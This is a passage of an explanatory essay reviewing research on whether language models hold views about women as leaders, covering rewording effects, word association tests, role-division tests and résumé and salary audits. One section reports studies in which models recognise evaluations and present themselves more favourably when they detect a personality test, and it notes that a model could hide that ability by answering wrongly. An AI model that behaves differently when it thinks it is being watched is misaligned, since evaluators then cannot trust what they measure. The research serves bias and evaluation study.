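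Nearly all of this suggests that answers to a question about women as managers will be stable. The models are large, the subject is close to women's rights, and GPT-5.2 strongly rejected the pro-male statement every time when Guey and colleagues varied the instructions at random. The pro-female statement drew milder and more varied replies, so rewording is more likely to change the answer there. Studies of the topic have so far focused mostly on the pro-male statement, where the answer is least likely to change.

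The choice of wordings also affects how certain a researcher can be. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had models play shoppers and react to 50 ways of saying that someone wants to buy sneakers. They split the 50 phrases into two groups and tested for a difference in the shoppers' interest. Both groups described the same product, so a sound test at the usual 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. Two standard tests found one in more than 80% of trials in some configurations. The tests assume that each shopper's response is independent, but a phrase that happens to sound appealing can raise the interest of many simulated shoppers at once.

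The same mistake is easy to make with a chat model's views on leadership. A thousand replies to one sentence give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that sentence, but very little evidence of how it responds to the claim in general. Helm and Priebe found that, for nearly every model, asking 20 wordings five times each detected real differences better than asking five wordings 20 times each.

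### When the model can tell that it is a test

Rewording a question usually doesn't change the situation in which it is asked. A bare statement followed by four options looks like a questionnaire however it is phrased, and people tend to present themselves more favorably on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested models for this bias with a standard 100-item personality questionnaire, varying how many items appeared in each prompt. A single item such as "I often feel blue" could come from anywhere, but 20 together are plainly a personality test. As the number of items per prompt rose from one to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and as less anxious. The average shift was 0.82 points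 on a five-point scale, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Its score for neuroticism, the trait people least want to have, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

Every model tested showed the effect, and it was generally stronger in larger and newer models. Given just five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell with over 90% accuracy that the items came from a personality survey. That does not prove that recognition caused the shift, because a model answering 20 items at once may be keeping its answers consistent with each other. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers became more flattering even with one item per prompt, by about as much as in a batch of five, which makes the consistency explanation less likely.

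Paraphrasing the items did not reduce the bias. A model can therefore be highly consistent across rewordings and still change its answers when there are signs of a test. Reversing the items reduced the bias from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations, so a tendency to agree may explain part of it, but not the rest.

None of these studies has repeated the experiment with leadership items, though it would be easy to do. A researcher could ask a model about female managers in a single question, then in the middle of 20 statements about sexism, and then with a note that the prompt comes from a bias test. The pro-male statement would be a poor choice again, since a model that already answers "strongly disagree" can't disagree more strongly. A borderline question, such as whether a quiet candidate of either sex would make a good chief executive, would leave room for the answer to change.

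Current models are better at spotting tests than those of 2024. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of models taking tests from 333 of models in ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

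These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and did not measure whether models raise the question by themselves or act on the answer. The figures also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Transcripts of real use looked more authentic to every judge when Claude models had written them, and the choice of writing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts. A model could also hide its ability by answering wrongly, which the researchers say nobody has tested.

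Models may detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a detector for each of six open models from the difference between its internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the detector separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would. Some of the separation may reflect differences in subject and style, since real users seldom write like a benchmark. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, several models mentioned being tested more often, so it is at least connected to what they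 write.

Models can therefore often recognise a test, and a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. Recognition changes answers to personality items, but we don't yet know whether it changes answers about women and men. A model could recognise the test and still answer as it would have answered anyone.

### What consistency can prove

Inconsistent answers count against a stable attitude only if the variants of a question mean the same thing, which is harder to guarantee than it seems. Moore and colleagues read through 657 English paraphrases of questions on controversial topics and removed three. In one case, a question about whether the government should provide a path to citizenship had become one about whether providing it was the government's responsibility. Someone who favoured the policy but didn't consider it a duty could consistently answer "yes" to the first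 and "no" to the second.

Many statements about leadership may look alike but make different claims, such as "men are better managers", "men are more natural leaders" and "men get better ratings as managers". Ratings can be biased, so a well-informed model might agree with the last statement for some fields and reject the first. A researcher who scored that as a contradiction would be penalising the model for knowing the research. Role-play raises a similar difficulty. Aldahoul and colleagues describe their results as positions that a model expresses in a given role, and a model that answers differently as a voter and as itself has not necessarily contradicted itself.

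High consistency is even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues give the example of a scoring method that assigns equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Its results would be perfectly consistent but meaningless. Something similar may explain why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than chat models on most of their measures. A base model that always gives "supports" and "opposes" nearly equal probability scores as highly consistent without leaning either way.

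A chat model's firm "no" about male managers expresses a position, but its consistency doesn't show where that position comes from. A learned value would produce the same "no" in every ordinary rewording, and so would a reply trained thousands of times. Developers can easily train on many phrasings of a sensitive question, and a network that has learned to respond to one phrasing will usually respond the same way to similar ones anyway. Moore and colleagues likewise call consistency necessary but not sufficient. Llama 3's perfect consistency on women's rights could therefore come from a learned value or a trained reply.

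Variants further from anything in training would separate the two explanations better, because a value should carry over to them and a drilled reply might not. For example, instead of presenting a statement about managers, the prompt could come from a user whose board wants "a safe pair of hands" and who asks whether to interview the men first. But this prompt also raises questions about employment law and how far to go along with a client. If the model helped put the men first, a critic could reasonably say that it was deferring to the board rather than revealing a view about women. Less familiar variants can therefore reveal more about generalisation, but it is harder to show that they still test the same attitude.

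## What do word association tests measure?

In a word association test, a researcher gives a model a list of words, such as "dominant" and "timid", and asks it to pair each one with a man's or a woman's name rather than give its opinion. If the pairings follow gender stereotypes, the researcher may conclude that the model has a bias its stated views don't reveal. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for years over how well the version for people predicts behaviour.

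### The human test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a sorting task on a computer. Words appear one at a time, and the participant presses one of two keys to sort each word left or right. In a test about gender and careers, the left key might at first be for men's names and office words, and the right key for women's names and family words. Later the office and family words switch sides, so men's names share a key with family words. Someone who associates men with careers should be faster and more accurate in the first arrangement. The score is the difference in average response time between the two arrangements, usually divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times so that people don't get higher scores just for responding slowly overall.

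The test is attractive mainly because participants have little time to compose an acceptable answer. But a difference in speed can have several causes. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* warns that an IAT effect is a difference in response times, not discriminatory behaviour, and may not be enough to infer a bias. For example, participants may be sorting the words by how much they stand out.

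Several reviews have therefore pooled studies that gave people the test and also measured their behaviour. They report the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the scores don't help predict behaviour and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who led the team that introduced the test in 1998, wrote one of these reviews with three colleagues. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) found an average correlation of 0.274 across 122 research reports. People's own statements about their attitudes predicted behaviour better overall, at 0.361. For racial discrimination, however, the IAT predicted better, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for people's statements, as one would expect if people hide unpopular views.

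In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) found a lower correlation, 0.148, for tests about Black and White people, and called the IAT a poor predictor. Tests of attitudes (general liking or disliking) had an average correlation of 0.16 with behaviour, but for tests of stereotypes it was only 0.03. A test that pairs women with words like "timid" is a stereotype test, so the 0.03 figure is more relevant here, although it comes from studies of race and ethnicity.

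The test's defenders, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* that the two reviews had counted different sets of correlations. They found that 100 correlations appeared identically in both reviews and averaged 0.259. Another 52 appeared only in the Oswald review and averaged 0.025. The 2009 review had left these out because neither theory nor the original researchers predicted a link. Many of the disputed correlations compared scores on a race test with behaviour towards White people. Greenwald and his co-authors concede that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a correlation of zero in those cases, since the score depends on how people respond to both racial groups. This weakens their case for leaving such results out.

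Their second argument is that small correlations can matter a great deal when they affect many people. Using police figures from New York City and a correlation of 0.148, they calculated that the yearly difference between stops of Black people and stops of White people would be about 10,000 smaller if every officer scored one standard deviation below average instead of one above. A critical blog, Replication Index, objects that the scores are measures, not causes, so lower scores need not narrow the difference. The defenders also accept that the test is a poor way to identify individuals who will discriminate. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6.

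*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), which Greenwald co-wrote, is the largest of these reviews, covering 217 reports and 36,071 people. The average correlation for the standard test was about 0.10, so scores account for about 1% of the variation in behaviour. Results varied so much that the correlation in a new study could be expected to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. Studies with the most favourable methods averaged 0.37, and those with the least favourable averaged 0.02. The favourable methods included measuring how people chose between two groups instead of how they treated one group. Unlike Oswald and colleagues, Kurdi and colleagues found no reliable difference between tests of attitudes and tests of stereotypes. But the typical study had only 40 participants, far too few to detect a correlation of 0.10.

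*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found a similarly low average of 0.079 across 250 outcomes. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that there is no evidence that the IAT measures anything implicit, or that it usefully improves on predictions based on what people say about themselves. Supporters and critics now roughly agree on the size of the correlation, and disagree mainly about what the scores mean and whether so small a correlation matters.

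These correlations don't directly apply to chat models. They show whether people with higher scores behave differently from people with lower scores, but an evaluator usually has one model and wants to know whether its average score predicts its average behaviour. The argument about scale applies even more strongly to chat models, because a single model may handle millions of requests, but it matters only once someone has shown that the score predicts what the model does.

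### Versions for language models

The first version for computers used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, a number that is 1 when they point in the same direction. The association of a word w with men is

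association(w) = average cos(w, male words) − average cos(w, female words).

If career words have a higher average association than family words, the embedding contains the stereotype. This method needs no prompt, so a model can't refuse or give a polite answer. But it measures how a system represents words, which may differ from what a chat model writes. Companies also often keep their models' embeddings private.

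Bai and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses only written answers, the LLM (large language model) Word Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order, and the model has to choose one of two names or labels for each. The career test might use Julia and Ben, with seven family words such as "children" and "wedding" and seven work words such as "salary" and "management". The science test contrasts humanities and arts subjects with scientific ones. The power test contrasts "weak", "follow", "submissive" and "timid" with "strong", "command", "dominant" and "confident".

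The power test is the most relevant to views of women as leaders, but it may not include the word "leader". The published paper gives "leader" and "supporter" as examples from its lists. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has fuller lists, but uses these words only as job roles in a separate decision test. The power test therefore seems to be mostly about dominance. Someone could associate dominance with men and still think that women lead just as well, perhaps because good leadership often requires other qualities.

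To score an answer on one of the gender tests, let F be the number of words the model gave to the woman and F_s the number of those that fit the stereotype of women. Let M and M_s be the same counts for the man. Then

score = F_s/F + M_s/M − 1.

A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, −1 that every pairing reversed it, and 0 that there was no lean.

For example, when GPT-4 sorted school subjects, it gave "girl" English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the girl's seven subjects are humanities or arts, and five of the boy's seven are sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 250% more likely to associate science with boys than with girls, but five sciences against two is 2.5 times as many, or 150% more.

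A single answer like this is weak evidence, because a random split of the 14 subjects into two groups of seven would score at least 0.43 about 14% of the time. The researchers therefore ran each test 50 times in each of four versions. They used 21 tests on race, gender, religion and health and eight models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 33,600 prompts. Three versions used different wordings of the instruction, and the fourth replaced the listed words with synonyms.

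### What the models did

On average, the models followed the stereotype in 19 of the 21 tests. The results were strongest for race, but these are hard to interpret because a model may treat "black" and "white" as colours. The table gives the average scores on the three tests about women's and men's roles and abilities, using the first wording of the instruction. It also gives the scores for two of these tests with synonyms.

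| Model | Career | Science | Power | Career, synonyms | Power, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
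| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The more capable models generally scored higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have erased some associations from small models while larger ones kept them. A simpler explanation is that the small models were bad at the task. A model that paired words with names at random would average about zero, the same as a careful model that balanced its answers, so we can't tell them apart from the score alone.

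Changes in wording also had large effects. Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 0.04 on the career test with the first instruction and 0.65 with another that meant the same thing. GPT-4's career score fell from 0.76 to 0.17 when synonyms replaced the original words, while its power score rose from 0.16 to 0.56. The new family words, which GPT-4 had generated, included "nuptials", "kinfolk" and "offspring". These words are unusual but mean much the same as "wedding", "relatives" and "children", so if GPT-4 had a general association between women and family life, replacing them should have changed the score less. Claude 3 Opus was steadier, scoring at least 0.58 on both tests in all four versions.

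GPT-4's low score on the power test is also misleading. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.43, and with 50 answers an interval this wide is possible only if nearly all the scores were close to 1 or −1. This means that in nearly every answer, GPT-4 gave all or almost all the strong words to one person and the weak words to the other. Judging by the average score, the man got the strong words in about 29 answers and the woman in about 21.

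So GPT-4 strongly tended to keep the strong words together but only slightly tended to give them to the man. It could also have averaged 0.16 by splitting the words almost evenly every time, which would be quite different behaviour. The researchers shuffled the names and the words, so the order of either may have determined who got which group. They could check this easily, because a model that followed the order would switch its answer whenever the names changed places.

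### From a score to an attitude

These results show that several models often reproduce gender stereotypes when they pair words with people, but it is much less clear whether this amounts to a hidden attitude. The human test is designed to record people's answers before they can edit them. A chat model is under no time pressure, and its pairings are written answers, just like its replies to direct questions. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that they measure associations indirectly, and do not claim that the model has anything unconscious.

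A closer equivalent of reaction time might be the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose a model is instructed to pair "command" with Dianne in one trial and with Steve in another. If it wrote more reasoning before pairing the word with Dianne, that would be evidence of an association that didn't come only from how the model chose to answer. It still wouldn't show that the model preferred Steve as a leader.

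A model may also be treating the prompt as a question about how people usually pair the words. Someone who studies sexism could easily match "wedding" with Julia and "salary" with Ben if told to choose, without thinking that Julia belongs at home. The model might sometimes be following real statistics. Far more men than women study engineering, so a model that paired subjects by university enrolment would probably get a positive score on the science test. A researcher could ask the model for the pairings twice, once as most people would make them and once as they should be. If the two lists matched, knowledge of the stereotype would explain the pairings less fully.

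The model may instead treat the prompt as a puzzle whose neatest solution is to give each name one of the two obvious groups of words. GPT-4's all-or-nothing answers on the power test fit this explanation well, because sorting the words by meaning seems to have mattered more than which name received them. But this doesn't fully explain Claude 3 Sonnet's answers. A model with no gender preference would give the strong words to the man half the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so much more often.

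The prompt also allows no answer such as "either" or "neither". A model that associates "management" equally with Julia and Ben still has to pick one, and following the stereotype is a sensible guess at what the user wants. By contrast, when GPT-4 could abstain on a benchmark of ambiguous stories, it correctly answered that there was not enough information for 99.8% of the questions about gender, according to Bai and colleagues. Those stories asked about particular people, so the comparison isn't exact, but adding "either" to the word test would show how much of the score depends on the forced choice.

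The published paper reports no refusals on the word test, but the preprint's tables have blank cells where a model would not answer. One blank cell is for Llama 2 Chat 7B on the power test with the second wording. The average for that test is 0.384, which is the sum of the other seven scores divided by eight, so the researchers evidently counted the refusal as zero, the same score as a balanced answer. Leaving the refusal out would raise the average to 0.439.

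When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people of all groups equally, its average score across the tests fell from 0.40 to 0.24. This suggests that the pairings depend partly on how the model interprets the task. But it doesn't rule out an underlying bias, since most of the score remained and some interventions can also temporarily shift people's scores on the human test.

The researchers also ran GPT-4's answers through a moderation tool, which flagged none of its pairings on the career, science and power tests. They take this as a sign that GPT-4 overlooks subtle bias. But the tool checked for content such as harassment, hate and violence, and a list that puts "wedding" next to "Julia" contains none of these, so the result is little evidence of what GPT-4 can recognise.

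Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive value of implicit bias is in dispute for both people and language models. They argue that nobody can list every decision in which a model might discriminate, so a quick test can serve as a "first indicator" of where to look. They also found that GPT-4 tended to make more stereotyped choices in their decision test when its word lists were more stereotyped, and that the word test predicted those choices better than embeddings did. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the choice that followed.

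The defence is reasonable if a high score leads to further testing rather than a verdict. A model with a high score on the career test is a good candidate for an experiment on promotions, for example. A high score doesn't rule out a general commitment to equal treatment, since a model with that commitment may still know the stereotype. Treating a low score as a pass is risky, because a model could get one by answering at random, by refusing, or by giving the strong words equally often to the man and the woman.

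### Evidence from newer models

In the preprint, Bai and colleagues also gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 after outside experts tested it for bias and other risks. They saw very little improvement over GPT-4. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and scores from its generation of models are a poor basis for predicting how a current model would pair leadership words.

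Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, compared how abstract people find about 100,000 English words and phrases with how strongly 12 language models associate them with men or women. The models ranged from older word embeddings to recent generative models. In all 12, more abstract terms had more male associations. The average correlation between maleness and concreteness was −0.174, and only −0.085 for single words, so the pattern is consistent but fairly weak.

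They also analysed experiments in which people and chat models received a word and named three others that came to mind. The more abstract the first word was, the more strongly the replies tended to be associated with men. The instructions did not mention gender or ask for a choice between a man and a woman, so a model could not have treated the task as a puzzle about matching names to stereotypes. This makes the result better evidence that gender associations appear in what models write even when the prompt does not invite them, although associating abstract words with men is very different from holding a view about who should lead.

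This finding also raises a problem for the career test. "Management" and "business" are more abstract than "children" and "wedding", so a model might give the work words to Ben partly because it links abstract words with men in general. A leadership test that contrasted "authority" with "nurse" would have the same problem. Researchers could reduce it by choosing words that people rate as equally abstract, such as "captain" and "nurse", but they would still need to check whom the model picks as captain.

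## Do its decisions about candidates and leaders match its words?

Researchers have mostly used two designs to compare a model's words with its decisions. In role-division tests, a model assigns a man and a woman to two different roles. In résumé audits, it judges the same résumé under a man's name and under a woman's. The results often conflict, since models tend to make the man the leader when they divide roles, but many favour the woman when they screen résumés.

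### Dividing roles between two people

GPT-4 gave the management workshop to Ben and the wedding workshop to Julia in the Relative Decision Test, designed by Bai and colleagues. In each trial, the model writes short profiles of two people who differ in sex, race, religion or health, then assigns each person one of two roles. A decision scores 1 if it follows the stereotype about the disadvantaged group and 0 if it reverses the stereotype, so an unbiased model would average 0.5. No single decision is clearly wrong, so the task is unlikely to prompt a guarded answer. The profiles change in every trial so that one odd description can't determine the result.

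Eight models from 2023 and 2024 leaned towards the stereotype in 19 of the 21 areas tested. On gender, the effect was strongest for work, where the models tended to give men the career workshop and the role of leader. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts, so the scores cover only the decisions they made.

These choices are closer than word pairings to what a manager might ask of a chat model, but they don't isolate a view about women as managers. Suppose a model rates Julia and Ben equally at running a management workshop, but rates Julia higher at running a wedding workshop. It would then make sense to give Ben the management workshop, and a stereotype about weddings would explain the whole result. A choice between two management workshops, one for executives and one for trainees, would avoid this problem.

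Another difficulty is that the model writes the profiles itself. It may give Ben a background in business and Julia one in event planning, and then reasonably assign the workshops to match. That would still be a bias, but in how the model described the couple rather than in how it compared two equally qualified people.

Research on people suggests that comparing two candidates reveals more bias than judging each alone. To test whether this holds for GPT-4, Bai and colleagues had it write a profile of one person and say yes or no to a role for that person. These yes-or-no answers were less biased than its comparisons. For example, it approved science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

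Averaged over all the stereotypes, GPT-4 approved the favourable role for 97% of people from disadvantaged groups and 93% of others, which shows no bias against the disadvantaged. But it approved the unfavourable role for 85% of people from disadvantaged groups and only 59% of others. Testing only whether it approves women as leaders would have missed this difference.

Comparisons can also make a small preference look large. Suppose a model rates Ben's suitability at 7.1 out of 10 and Julia's at 7.0, and approves anyone above 5. It approves both when it judges them separately, but picks Ben every time if it has to choose. Neither format shows that the difference is only a tenth of a point. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also contribute, because people train models by comparing replies and this may amplify biases in relative judgements, but they did not test this.

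The researchers tested whether GPT-4's word pairings predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the word association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. If the probability of a stereotyped decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the word list may have shaped the decision. The researchers combined the tasks so that they could match each word list with one decision. They could instead have run the tasks in separate conversations and checked whether the stereotypes with the highest word scores also had the most biased decisions. They acknowledge that the decisions mirror the content of the word lists, which probably strengthens the link further.

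### Changing the name on a résumé

Economists developed résumé audits to study human employers. In a well-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out otherwise identical résumés and found that those with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. With a chat model, a researcher can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name or pronouns. If W is the number of résumés for which only the woman gets an interview, M the number for which only the man does, and N the total, then

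gap in interview rates = (W − M) / N.

If 14 résumés out of 100 succeed only under the woman's name and 3 only under the man's, the gap is 11 percentage points in favour of women. Résumés that succeed or fail under both names add nothing to it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash screen real IT résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompts gave little context, interview rates barely differed by race or gender, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These gaps consistently favoured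 Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones, but in one highly selective setting Claude Sonnet 4 chose women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than men.

Some of the details came from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity, but that praise probably doesn't explain the gaps. Deleting those passages left gaps of similar size, and a description of Palantir's culture also produced them.

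Part of the increase may come from lower acceptance rates. In the bare setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. A model that accepts 95% overall can't have a gap of more than 10 points, because even if every woman succeeded, 90% of the men would too. With realistic details, Mistral Small accepted only 40%, and its racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. A slight preference changes the outcome only for borderline candidates, and a selective employer has more of them, so the details may have exposed an existing preference. Either way, an employer who tested the model only in the bare setting would wrongly conclude that it was fair.

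The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, the model gave two explanations that each sound plausible alone but conflict when compared. It chose to interview "Tamika Williams" because the skills from her military career were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same career, because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

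Models sometimes mention gender in their reasoning when it affects their hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its reasoning. In some of the hiring results, gender had a significant effect, but the model mentioned gender too often for it to count as hidden.

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the open models. Each layer of a network represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" that tracks gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

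v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, and u is the gender direction scaled to length 1. The product v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the male and female averages. They edited race the same way, at the same time. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, although the directions came from short invented scenarios rather than real résumés.

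This result is better evidence about the cause than the written reasoning, because changing the model's representation of race and gender changed its decisions. But in the realistic setting, the edit raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 67%. Raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would add only 6 points to the overall rate, so the edit probably changed something else too. The result also doesn't explain why gender mattered. A model might associate women's names with better candidates, or it might be trying to compensate for discrimination elsewhere.

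Models also favour women in a Japanese setting. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one to five models under 12 men's and 12 women's names. The models scored résumés with women's names an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. A difference this small would matter mainly between closely matched candidates.

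Telling the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the difference only slightly, to 0.14. Removing the names almost eliminated it. This result was inevitable because the names were the only difference between the two versions, though Hoffstedde and colleagues take it as evidence that names carry the gender signal.

Larger audits have found the same lean. Guey and colleagues cite one by David Rozado in which all 22 models tested favoured candidates with women's names across 70 professions.

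### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

The results are much more mixed when models see no résumé. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the models had to pick either Mr. X or Ms. X to interview, and the prompt described the two as equally qualified. The researchers then swapped the order of the two names in the prompt. The table gives the share of recommendations that went to the woman, with a simple average of the two orders.

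| Model | Original order | Names swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models favour men, but three of the six chose the woman more often even in the original order. Ministral seemed the most biased against women in that order, but it chose the woman almost every time when the names were swapped, so it was evidently responding to position. Averaged over both orders, three models favoured women, Ministral had almost no preference, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen favoured men. Llama 3.1 and Qwen were also the only two whose choices hardly depended on the order.

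The evidence that models steer men towards better-paid work is stronger. To compare the models fairly, the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each model's probability of "Ms." until the model chose women for half of the jobs. Five of the six models then chose women for jobs that paid less on average than the jobs they chose men for, while Llama 3 did the reverse. Among the five, the difference was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1 and about 57% for Ministral.

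In Llama 3.1's unadjusted choices, the pay gap disappeared once the researchers compared jobs with the same occupation, location, requirements and working hours. The model was mostly matching women with lower-paid kinds of work, rather than preferring men for the better-paid of two similar jobs.

### Estimating pay

A model can favour women for a job and still offer them less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period, which are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers showed each model 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked in separate prompts how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Taken together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men, and they usually rated women as more qualified.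 Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the largest, from a Mistral model hiring consultants, was 11 cents.

Later work on salaries also found a gap in favour of men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Giving the models the fairness-trained role did not reliably reduce the gap.

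But Keita and colleagues gave the male and female versions different descriptions as well as different names and pronouns. The descriptions followed stereotypes, so a woman might be "empathetic" and a "people manager" while a man was "decisive" and a "technical lead". To separate the two influences, they took 300 of the résumés and combined male and female names with both kinds of description. The total gap is the effect of the name plus the effect of the wording. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate. "Name" includes pronouns and titles such as "Mr.", and "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

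| Model | Recruiter: male name | Recruiter: male-coded wording | Expert: male name | Expert: male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and a man's name did so in four. In those four cases, the name accounted for between 32% and 59% of the gap. A large part of the apparent pay gap was therefore a response to words like "decisive", whoever they described. This could still harm women, because if people who write references call women warm and men assertive, a model that gives higher estimates for assertive language will give men higher salaries even if the candidate's sex has no direct effect.

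### Why the results point in different directions

The studies conflict partly because they measured different outputs. A salary estimate is partly a forecast, so a lower figure for a woman may reflect the fact that women earn less on average rather than a view that she deserves less. An interview decision is more obviously a matter of fair treatment, so training against discrimination may affect it more. Gerszberg and colleagues asked what pay the model would offer, not what the candidate was likely to earn, which somewhat weakens the forecasting explanation. But the model could have based its offer on market rates. Keita and colleagues suggest that different outputs may explain why their results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, though they did not test this.

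Stereotypes about occupations and the order of the names have more influence when the model has little information about the candidates. A résumé gives it evidence of ability, but a choice between Mr. X and Ms. X gives it little except a job advertisement and two titles.

The wording of a job advertisement can reverse which gender scores higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 job advertisements in assertive language ("competitive", "decisive") and 20 in cooperative language ("collaborative", "supportive"). Six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited a candidate, whose profile stayed the same except for the label "male" or "female". For the cooperative advertisements, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. For the assertive ones, women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. The difference between men's two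 averages was not statistically significant.

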